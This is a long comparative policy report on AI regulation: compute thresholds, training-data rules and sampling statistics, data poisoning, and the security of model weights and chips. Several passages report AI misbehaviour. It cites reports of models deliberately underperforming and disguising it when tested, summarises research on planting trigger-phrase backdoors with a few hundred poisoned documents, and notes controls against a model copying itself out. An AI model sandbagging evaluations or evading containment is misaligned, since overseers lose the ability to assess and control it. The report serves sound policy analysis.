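Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count.

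Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost five times the EU's threshold and slightly less than half of California's. The same model would pass the EU's threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

The company can check the figure against its hardware use. According to the law firm BCLP's note *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission accepts both tracking chips and calculating from the model's architecture. If the company has 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, the training should take about 87 days. If the company logged 200 days on the same chips, the first estimate probably left something out.

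The table shows the duties that follow for this model, and for a version trained on three times as many tokens.

| Place | At 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | At 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model; also documentation and a copyright policy | The same |
| California | None under S.B. 53 | Publish information on the model and report critical incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |
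| New York, from January 2027 | None under the RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports, with revenue above $500 million |
| South Korea | None from compute | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report to the ministry, if the other conditions apply |
| China | Safety assessment and filing, if a public service can shape opinion | The same |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the developer expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. Publishing the model under an open-source licence wouldn't remove these duties, because the Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

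Triggers based on use can still apply to the same model. If a customer in Seoul or Paris builds it into software that ranks job applicants, that software is classed as high-impact in South Korea or high-risk in the EU, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

Few models were above the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026. In May, the research group Epoch AI tracked three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so these counts depend on outside estimates and probably miss some models.

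### The dispute over compute thresholds

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. A capability test needs a finished model, and the model may distort the results. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that deliberately did worse, and disguised it, after detecting that they were being evaluated. A model's behavior during a test doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

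The usual objection to compute thresholds is that compute becomes a worse measure of capability over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, while cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed any fixed threshold. A threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing small, dangerous ones.

Europe's problem so far is mostly that the threshold covers too many models. The Commission said in 2024 that it set the 10^25 threshold to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to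 ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Article 52 of the Act already lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but only as an exception.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, a stricter predecessor of S.B. 53 that covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

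Supporters of thresholds reply that officials can change the number. The Commission has to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so without a new law. However, the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026, a year after France and Germany's complaint became public. In California, a state department recommends updates each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. Raising the threshold also does nothing about small, dangerous models. The EU can address those by designation, but California has no equivalent power. CSIS recommends that American lawmakers consider one.

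A newer objection to compute thresholds is that they miss compute used outside the main training run. Both the EU and California count later fine-tuning towards the total, which answers part of the objection, but neither counts compute used when somebody runs the model. An operator can therefore get better results from a model below the threshold by letting it reason for an hour instead of a minute, or by having it produce a hundred answers and keeping the best.

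One reply is that extra reasoning usually achieves more with a stronger model, so training compute still helps identify which models to examine first. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold as a filter, because the developer of a model above it has to test the model and can give it plenty of time to reason during the tests. The defence doesn't cover a model just below the threshold, whose developer may have no legal duty to test it.

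### China's three grading factors

TC260 grades risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, not by training compute. The committee introduced these factors in version 2.0 of its framework, along with five risk levels that SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In version 3.0, the grade determines which countermeasures an organisation should choose.

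Suppose two companies build on the same language model. One offers an app that drafts advertisements for a few hundred shops, whose owners read every draft. The other sells an agent that balances a province's electricity supply without human approval. The agent is riskier on all three factors: a power grid is a more dangerous setting, the system acts with more autonomy, and a mistake could affect millions of people. Both products would fall on the same side of a compute threshold because they use the same model. The EU's high-risk list would distinguish them by purpose, but it would not separately account for the number of people affected.

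SESEC reported in 2025 that TC260 was looking for experts to help draft a national standard on grading AI applications, and the committee released a draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, an organisation first classifies an application by its scenario, its intelligence and its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. It then assigns each risk one of five levels based on the risk's probability and the severity of its impact. The whole application gets the strictest level that applies, so one major risk should be enough to make it a major-risk application.

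Scale of use is not one of the draft's three classification dimensions, but it presumably still affects severity, since a fault that reaches more people does more damage.

The standard was still a draft in late 2026. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, which would make the comment period fourteen months. TC260 normally allows 60 days, which would have ended on 13 September 2026, so the year may be a mistake.

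Like a use trigger, this grading does not cover a powerful model that a company has trained but not yet put to any use. The draft is for developers and operators of AI applications, and such a model has no application scenario to grade.

### Which harms count

Even where two governments cover the same model, they may require its developer to look for different dangers. CSIS compared six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic, and found more agreement on how to govern models than on what to govern. All nine call for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks matter and how much harm counts as catastrophic.

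The agreement is real but not very surprising, because, as CSIS points out, many of the same companies and researchers took part in several of these processes. Bengio, for example, supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's Code. The agreement would be better evidence that the four measures are the right ones if the nine governments and companies had reached them separately. The sample also includes no Asian laws.

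All the American bills cover cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The EU's Code also covers societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

China's categories overlap with both. Sheehan and Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) highlight a warning in version 2.0 of the framework that extremists and terrorists might use a model's document retrieval to obtain weapons knowledge. The framework also covers loss of human control. The draft grading standard adds a separate domain for harm to cognition, meaning what people think and believe. This domain is closer to the EU's concern with manipulation than to anything in the American bills.

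Definitions of catastrophe differ even more. S.B. 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. New York's lawmakers first set the threshold at 100 deaths, then lowered it to 50. The EU has no equivalent category. Its "serious incidents" include serious harm to even one person, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

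Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine to sixty people in separate homes, and they all die. In the EU, each death could be a serious incident. In California, the deaths wouldn't meet the definition of a catastrophe, because they didn't happen in a single incident and bad medical advice isn't one of the listed kinds. An earlier comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, identified this sort of gap, where no mechanism adds up related incidents that are each too small to count.

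How much these differences matter depends on whether developers make separate versions of a model for each market. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. On the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so Europe's wider list of harms mainly protects Europeans. On the second, the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and customising it for each market would be so expensive that companies signing the Code will follow it worldwide.

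## Controls on training data

Rules on training data apply before there is a model to test. Governments often describe their goal as "data quality", but the phrase covers four different aims:

- Lawful origin: the developer had the right to collect the data and train on it.
- Acceptable content: the data is free of material that the government or the developer wants to keep out of the model, such as weapons designs.
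- Fitness for the task: the data accurately represents the people and situations that the system will deal with.
- Protection against tampering: nobody has altered the data to change how the model behaves.

Suppose a company uses ten years of its own personnel files to train software that ranks job applicants. Its employees may have consented, and the files may contain nothing offensive, but the software could still be unfit for ranking engineers if the company hired hardly any female engineers in those years. If a dishonest clerk also altered a few hundred files, checks on consent, content and representativeness would probably all miss the changes.

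China's rules focus on where training data comes from and what it contains, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems focus on whether the data is fit for the system's purpose. The EU relies mainly on disclosure for general-purpose models, as California does for generative AI. US federal agencies have published advice on tampering, which is harder to find by inspecting data than problems with origin, content or fitness.

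### China's rules on sources, content and annotation

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out detailed data rules for companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public. SAMR is China's market regulator. TC260 prepared the standard, which took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing procedure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation in May 2026.

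Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset, the company must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must sample the data again, and it may not train on data from any source above the 5% limit. The managerial duty is to record both checks and what the company did about sources that failed.

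Illegal and unhealthy information covers 29 types of risk in four groups. One group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or promotes terrorism or pornography. The other three are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights such as defamation. The 5% limit therefore serves both political censorship and aims that most governments share.

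A company must also use several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. If it uses foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, it must combine this with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, though SAMR doesn't give a ratio. Managers must write the requirement for diverse sources into the company's internal rules and keep records of which data the company used.

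The company must also be able to trace where its data came from. The evidence depends on how it got the data:

- For open-source data, it follows the licence or obtains an authorisation.
- For data it collects itself, it keeps collection records and leaves out anything that others have clearly put off limits, for example through robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid.
- For purchased data, it needs a valid contract and the supplier's assurances about source, quality and safety. It must review those assurances, and it can't use the data if the supplier has none to give.
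- For text that users type in, it keeps a record of their authorisation. Users must be able to switch off this use of their text, in no more than four clicks if the switch is in a menu.

After obtaining the data, the company filters all of it using methods such as keywords, classification models (which sort content into categories) and manual spot checks. The suggested keyword library has at least 10,000 terms and must be updated weekly. The company also puts someone in charge of intellectual property and opens a channel for complaints about it. Assessors interview that person to check whether they understand the job. The company needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive.

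The last group of rules covers annotation, in which people label data or write example answers for the system to learn from. Annotators must take safety training and pass an assessment. The person who labels an item may not also review it. A reviewer must approve every item meant to teach the model safe behaviour. For items that teach it ordinary tasks, the company must check a sample of each batch, redo the batch if it finds inaccurate content, and discard the batch if it finds illegal content.

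Two companion standards took effect on the same day and go into more detail. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) divides annotation among labelers, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who check the others' work. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail review, the company must discard the batch. When somebody corrects a label, the record must include both versions, who made each one, and when. In an appendix example, annotators produce a good and a bad answer to a question about how to make a perpetual motion machine. The good answer explains why the machine is physically impossible, and the bad one gives design steps. The model learns from both, so strict content rules can still allow bad material in training data if it is labeled correctly.

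SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) sets more exact requirements for traceability. A company must attach the web address to each item it takes from a website, and mark separate training batches so it can trace what went into each. It must also have a written data security policy that covers incident response, and regularly train and test staff in key posts.

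This standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which is hard to apply. Read literally, the rule would limit a company to 100 sources of Chinese text, while a web crawl covers millions of sites. Assessors presumably count broad kinds of source, such as websites, partner organisations and users.

The training-data standard also covers text that another AI system wrote. TC260 lists flawed synthetic data as a risk in version 3.0 of its framework because a model trained on it can lose rare information and amplify existing errors. Under the standard, a company that fine-tunes a model on synthetic data (trains it further for a particular purpose) must record which service and version produced the data, and when. It also needs a procedure for finding false statements in the data before they affect the model.

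### What a sample of 4,000 items can show

In an appendix to the main standard, SAMR sets out how to assess whether a company has followed the data rules. Most of the checks use samples.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of source checks | 10% of records | No collection from, or training on, sources above 5% |
| Self-collected data | 1,000 items, and 100 of these for a second check | Collection records for all; nothing off limits among the 100 |
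| Purchased data | 10% of transactions | Contract, supplier's assurances and a record of the company's review |
| Content, read by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Content, read by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Annotation work | 10 sets of task records | Different people labelled and reviewed |

The manual check of content is the easiest to analyse. Out of 4,000 items, at most 160 may be bad. If a share *p* of the whole corpus is bad and the sample is random, the number of bad items in the sample, X, follows a binomial distribution:

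P(pass) = P(X ≤ 160), where X ~ Binomial(4,000, *p*)

If 5% of the items are bad, the sample contains 200 bad items on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. The chance of drawing 160 or fewer, almost three standard deviations below the average, is about 0.2%.

| Bad items in the corpus | Expected in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
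| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

A random sample of 4,000 items is enough to distinguish a corpus with 3% bad content from one with 5%. A sample of that size is about as informative for a billion documents as for a million, so the check takes little work even for large developers.

The software check requires a higher pass rate than the manual check. A corpus with 3.5% bad items would usually pass the manual check, but it could pass the software check only if the software failed to flag more than 40% of the bad items. SAMR doesn't explain why the pass rates differ. A plausible reason is that keywords and classifiers miss bad items that people notice, so a corpus needs a higher pass rate on the software check to be equally clean.

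SAMR sets no minimum sample size for checks on individual sources, which makes these checks weaker than they appear. A company that reads only 20 pages of a website would accept a site with 8% bad content about half the time, and assessors would still find this nearly useless check properly recorded.

A pass rate also counts every bad item equally. In a corpus of a billion documents, 3.5% is 35 million, and the result is the same whether these are rude comments or instructions for making explosives. To catch rare but dangerous material, a company has to rely on filtering the entire corpus. The standard has separate tests of the finished model's answers, which may catch some of what the filters missed.

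### Fitness for purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU has no comparable limit on bad content in the data for high-risk systems. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. This qualification lets a provider keep data with some errors if it could not reasonably have removed them and the data still suits the intended purpose. The short summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page (text as of 27 July 2026) omits the qualification.

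The data must also suit the place where the system will be used and the people it will be used on. For the software that ranks job applicants, the provider would have to consider whether files from a head office in Paris are a useful guide to applicants to a shipyard in Brittany. If no single dataset meets the requirements, the law allows the provider to combine several that together do. For a high-risk system that doesn't learn from data, the requirements apply only to the data used to test it.

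The managerial duty is data governance. The provider has to manage and examine:

- its design choices, and where the data came from;
- how it labelled, cleaned and updated the data;
- what it assumes the data measures;
- whether it has enough suitable data, and what is missing;
- possible biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and what it does about them.

Providers can be wrong about what their training data measures. Personnel files, for example, record whom managers promoted, and a provider that treats promotion as a measure of ability may be wrong. Filtering out offensive content or using a larger sample would not reveal this error.

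Checking for bias can require data that privacy law protects. A provider can hardly tell whether its software treats ethnic groups equally without knowing each applicant's ethnicity. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved the rule on such checks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

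Excluding harmful content from training data can make the data less fit for a system's purpose. A system that detects hate speech, for example, has to learn from hate speech. A hiring system's data could also pass every Chinese content check and still be unfit because it includes no applicants over fifty. Fitness is the better test for a system with one known purpose. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, because nobody can say which population its data should represent. This is probably why the EU chose a different approach for general-purpose models.

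Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify sample sizes or pass rates. Until harmonised standards set numerical criteria, two providers could disagree about whether the same dataset is "sufficiently" representative.

### Disclosure in the EU and California

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out two data duties for developers of general-purpose models in the EU, including open-source models. Developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Neither duty limits harmful content or requires the data to be representative.

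The technical part of the copyright policy is to recognise and respect reservations by rightsholders who don't want others to mine their work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes how the voluntary Code of Practice makes the policy more specific. A developer that signs the Code agrees to obey robots.txt and not to get around technical barriers to scraping. On the managerial side, it agrees to assign responsibility for the policy and to give rightsholders a contact and a way to complain.

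Developers must use a European Commission template for the summary of training data. It covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the sources, and some of the processing, such as how the developer removed illegal content. The Commission expects developers to name the crawlers they used to collect web data, give the collection period and list the top 10% of scraped domains. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The managerial duty is to publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If further training requires an update, the developer publishes one every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

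The list of domains is a compromise between copyright holders and developers with trade secrets. A national newspaper will probably appear on such a list, but a small blog probably won't, even if the developer used it.

Most summaries so far contain much less than the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), written days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, reports mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Some wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether they did.

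The number of summaries has since doubled. AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 and lists 46 more models that seem to need one. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the tracker now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The best grades went to small developers with open projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary because a variant of a model doesn't always need a separate one. Still, the small developers' results show that developers can complete the template properly.

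California's A.B. 2013, in force since January 2026, requires any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post documentation about its training data on its website. The documentation must describe the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, and how the data serves the system's purpose. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The developer must post this before release and again after each substantial modification. Unlike S.B. 53, the law has no compute threshold, so it also covers small developers.

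A developer can comply with A.B. 2013 by accurately describing its training data, even if the data is terrible. Disclosure helps only if someone outside the company, such as a publisher, journalist or business customer, reads the documentation and can act on it. This is a reasonable way to protect copyright, since rightsholders have a motive to check and a legal claim. It is weaker as a safety measure because few outsiders could tell from a general description whether a dataset contains dangerous material, and none could tell whether someone had tampered with it.

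### Data poisoning and the limits of inspection

Percentage limits on bad content make sense if harm grows with the share of bad data, which does not seem to be true of data poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. The behaviour they chose, producing gibberish, was harmless.

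About 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size tested to produce gibberish, although the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. If the number needed stays this low, attackers won't have to plant more documents as developers train on more data, as they would if they needed a fixed percentage. It remains unclear from the experiment whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for behaviours more harmful than gibberish.

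The Chinese sampling check has almost no chance of finding such an attack. If 250 poisoned documents sit among a billion, the expected number in a sample of 4,000 is:

4,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

The sample therefore contains a poisoned document about 0.1% of the time. People would have to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of encountering one. At a minute each, that would take one person roughly a hundred years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the document as poisoned.

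Even if a sample of 4,000 items happened to include one poisoned document, it would still pass easily. The software check covers far more data, and its 10% sample would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But its keywords and classifiers look for the listed types of illegal and unhealthy content, which a poisoned document need not contain. Random sampling therefore works well for measuring common problems that a reader can recognise, such as abusive text or missing collection records, but it can't show that rare or disguised items are absent.

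Better screening doesn't remove all the risk from training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found in small models that harmful data can have a stronger effect alongside clean data. A company therefore can't assume that a varied mix of sources will offset a few bad ones.

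Chinese regulators recommend checking training data for poisoning but do not require it. In the companion standard on training data, SAMR recommends that companies look for poisoned items and repair or remove them. It describes attacks that make the whole model worse and attacks that produce wrong answers to particular inputs. Both this recommendation and the one to have a data security team with a supervisory department are optional items in the assessment, so a company can pass without following either. Because the available detection methods are poor, making the check compulsory might only have produced more paperwork.

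American federal agencies put more weight on the history of data than on its content. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance they wrote with Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. The technical measures include encryption, access controls, digital signatures on approved changes, and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The managerial measures are choosing reliable sources, recording where data came from and how it has changed, and repeating the risk assessment regularly.

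Hashes are useful for datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. A page that was harmless when the list was compiled in 2024 may have different content when a developer downloads it in 2026. If the list includes a hash of the original page, the developer can detect the change and leave the page out. A hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the list was compiled, because the hash will still match.

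When data was poisoned from the start, records of its origin mainly help developers check afterwards whether a page reported as poisoned is in the dataset, as the UK's cyber security code recommends. Removing the page doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it, so the developer may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. The main Chinese standard also calls for companies to regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which can reveal poisoning that no one has reported.

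## Controls on computing facilities and model weights

The phrase "compute control" covers three different jobs:

- Facility security keeps a data centre running and keeps intruders out of it.
- Weight security keeps people from copying a trained model.
- Access control determines who may buy chips, rent them or use a powerful model.

Suppose a developer in Seoul trains a model on chips rented from a cloud firm. If an attacker takes over the software that assigns work to the chips, the cloud firm has a facility security problem. If an employee steals the finished model by copying it to a drive, the developer has a weight security problem. If the US government refuses a licence for the cloud firm's next shipment of chips, that is access control, which can apply even when neither company has done anything wrong. Companies have their own reasons to secure facilities and weights, but access control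 loses them customers, so governments usually have to impose it.

The compute thresholds in European and American laws are a separate matter because they neither protect computers nor stop anyone from using them.

### Keeping computing facilities secure

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 named two risks for computing infrastructure: attackers could use up computing resources, and a security threat could spread from one facility to another. TC260 lists more risks in version 3.0. It warns that chips, the platforms that schedule work on them and the networks that link data centres may contain flaws or backdoors, or be unreliable. As a result, somebody could tamper with a model, steal its weights, hijack a training job or interrupt a computation.

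An attacker who controls the scheduling platform could train a model at the customer's expense, or alter the customer's training run without entering the customer's network. A cruder attack is to exhaust resources by sending a flood of long requests, which keeps the chips busy until paying users can't get an answer. Threats spread more easily when an operator pools different kinds of chips from different suppliers, since the least secure machine may offer a way into the rest.

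To address these risks, TC260 recommended in version 1.0 that operators keep platforms running, check their suppliers and promptly repair flaws in hardware and software. In practice, the main managerial duty is probably to keep an inventory, because an operator can't deal with a flawed type of chip without knowing which machines contain it.

Inventories are hard to keep when many companies stand between the chip and its final user. A hospital may buy a diagnostic service from a software firm, which rents computers from a cloud firm, which bought its servers from an assembler. Each contract covers only the next company in the chain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report supported by Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, describes such chains as globally distributed and increasingly opaque, and warns of gaps in accountability.

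China's national standard for AI computing platforms, GB/T 45958-2025, took effect on 1 February 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms*, it applies at all stages of the design cycle. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard. The binding duties come from China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to protect their systems according to a grade based on how much damage a failure would do.

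The EU also relies mainly on general cybersecurity law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. But developers often rent that infrastructure from cloud firms and data centre operators, which come under the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 law on the security of important services.

NIS2 pairs technical and managerial controls unusually clearly. Operators must have technical measures such as access control, encryption, backups and supply chain security. Their directors must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and they can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. However, NIS2 has no special rules for AI. A data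 centre that stores a frontier model's weights has the same basic duties as one that runs payroll software, although those duties scale with risk.

The United States has no general federal law like NIS2. Cloud firms that sell to federal agencies go through the FedRAMP security authorisation programme, and a 2023 rule requires listed companies to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of judging it to be material. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary. A private company that trains a frontier model in its own data centre may therefore have few federal security duties beyond those in its contracts.

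### Protecting model weights

Theft of model weights is worse than an outage because nobody can undo the theft. The thief gets the model without paying to train it, and the stolen copy can be copied again.

The size of the file gives defenders some help. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. The time needed to copy it over a network is:

time = parameters × bytes per parameter / transfer speed

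At 125 megabytes per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, copying the weights takes less than two hours. If the developer limits traffic leaving the server to one megabyte per second, it takes about nine days, and at a tenth of that speed about three months. A chat service can still operate under such a limit because one megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of text. A slower theft gives the security team more time to notice it, but only if somebody reads the alerts. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive.

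*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used measure of weight security. It identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
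| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Defining a security level by the attacker it must stop has an advantage over a checklist, because a company can complete a checklist and still be easy to steal from. But nobody can verify a claim to have reached SL4 without attacking the company as skillfully as a state agency would. RAND judged that defending weights against the most capable states would take years of further investment and probably government help.

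The EU's Code of Practice also defines security in terms of attackers. A developer that signs it sets a "security goal" naming those its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. That minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The goal has to cover states only if the developer expects them to attack, but the developer of a model that can break into computer networks would find it hard to argue that no government is interested in it.

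An appendix to the Code sets out measures for reaching the goal. A developer may use others if they achieve the same objective.

| Aim | Technical measure | Managerial duty |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | Alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device | Keep a register of all devices and places that store weights |
| Protect stored weights | Strong encryption, with the keys in dedicated security hardware | Admit only necessary staff to data centres, and inspect the sites |
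| Limit access | Multi-factor login and limits on output | Authorise each person and program, and audit the list at least every six months |
| Reduce insider threats | Isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself out | Check the backgrounds of staff with access, and train staff to report suspicious behaviour |
| Find weaknesses | Intrusion detection and regular simulated attacks | Have a team that handles alerts, and bring in outside reviewers if the company lacks expertise |

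The measures in the fourth row treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, which is unusual in cybersecurity. This approach makes sense for a system that can run code, because a model inside the developer's network may have more access than most employees.

The register is perhaps the most useful managerial duty, because engineers copy weights for testing, backups and new data centres, and may forget to encrypt some of the copies. Signatories also have to keep the plan current. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories review their whole safety and security framework every 12 months, or sooner if necessary.

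A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. The commitment also ends when the developer publishes the weights. Both exceptions make sense because a thief would gain little, but they make Europe's security requirements depend partly on what developers elsewhere release.

California's S.B. 53 has much less detail. A large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The managerial control is a general duty to follow that framework. The legislature did not specify which attackers to defend against, or any encryption or audits. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach, though the version the New York legislature first passed required protection against "sophisticated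 actors".

The rules differ more on what developers must report after a theft. In California, unauthorised access to weights or their theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report under that heading that a foreign agency had stolen its best model. Signatories of the EU's Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The European rule is better designed for this risk because stolen copies may circulate for months before anyone is hurt.

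Many developers have their own policies on weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve developers' policies and lists weight security among their shared elements. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework based its security recommendations on RAND's levels. In April 2026 the company introduced a stricter "Security Level 2+" standard, presumably between RAND's second and third levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside review, welcomes the new standard but calls the governance section thin and notes how much still depends on the company's own judgement. In this case, technical controls have advanced faster than managerial ones.

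### Who may obtain chips and powerful models

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Chips are easier to control than software because few companies make the best ones and each shipment has a destination. Exporters' managerial duties are to screen buyers, look into what the chips are for and keep records. These checks work less well after the sale, when a buyer in a third country can pass the chips on.

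American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have extended the chip controls to most countries and required licences for some model weights above an adjustable compute threshold. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which is now defunct. In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy towards China, agreeing to consider licence applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal.

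Chip controls were still in place in December 2026, but their future was uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between strict enforcement and a transactional approach, in which Washington bargains with China over the controls. It describes a middle path as more likely than either.

A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. By early 2026 the department hadn't finalised the proposal, so cloud firms had no general duty to run such checks. Under guidance from May 2025, a cloud firm may need a licence if it knows that a customer from China will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a firm that doesn't verify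 its customers often won't know who they are or what they plan to train. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled chips under export law, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

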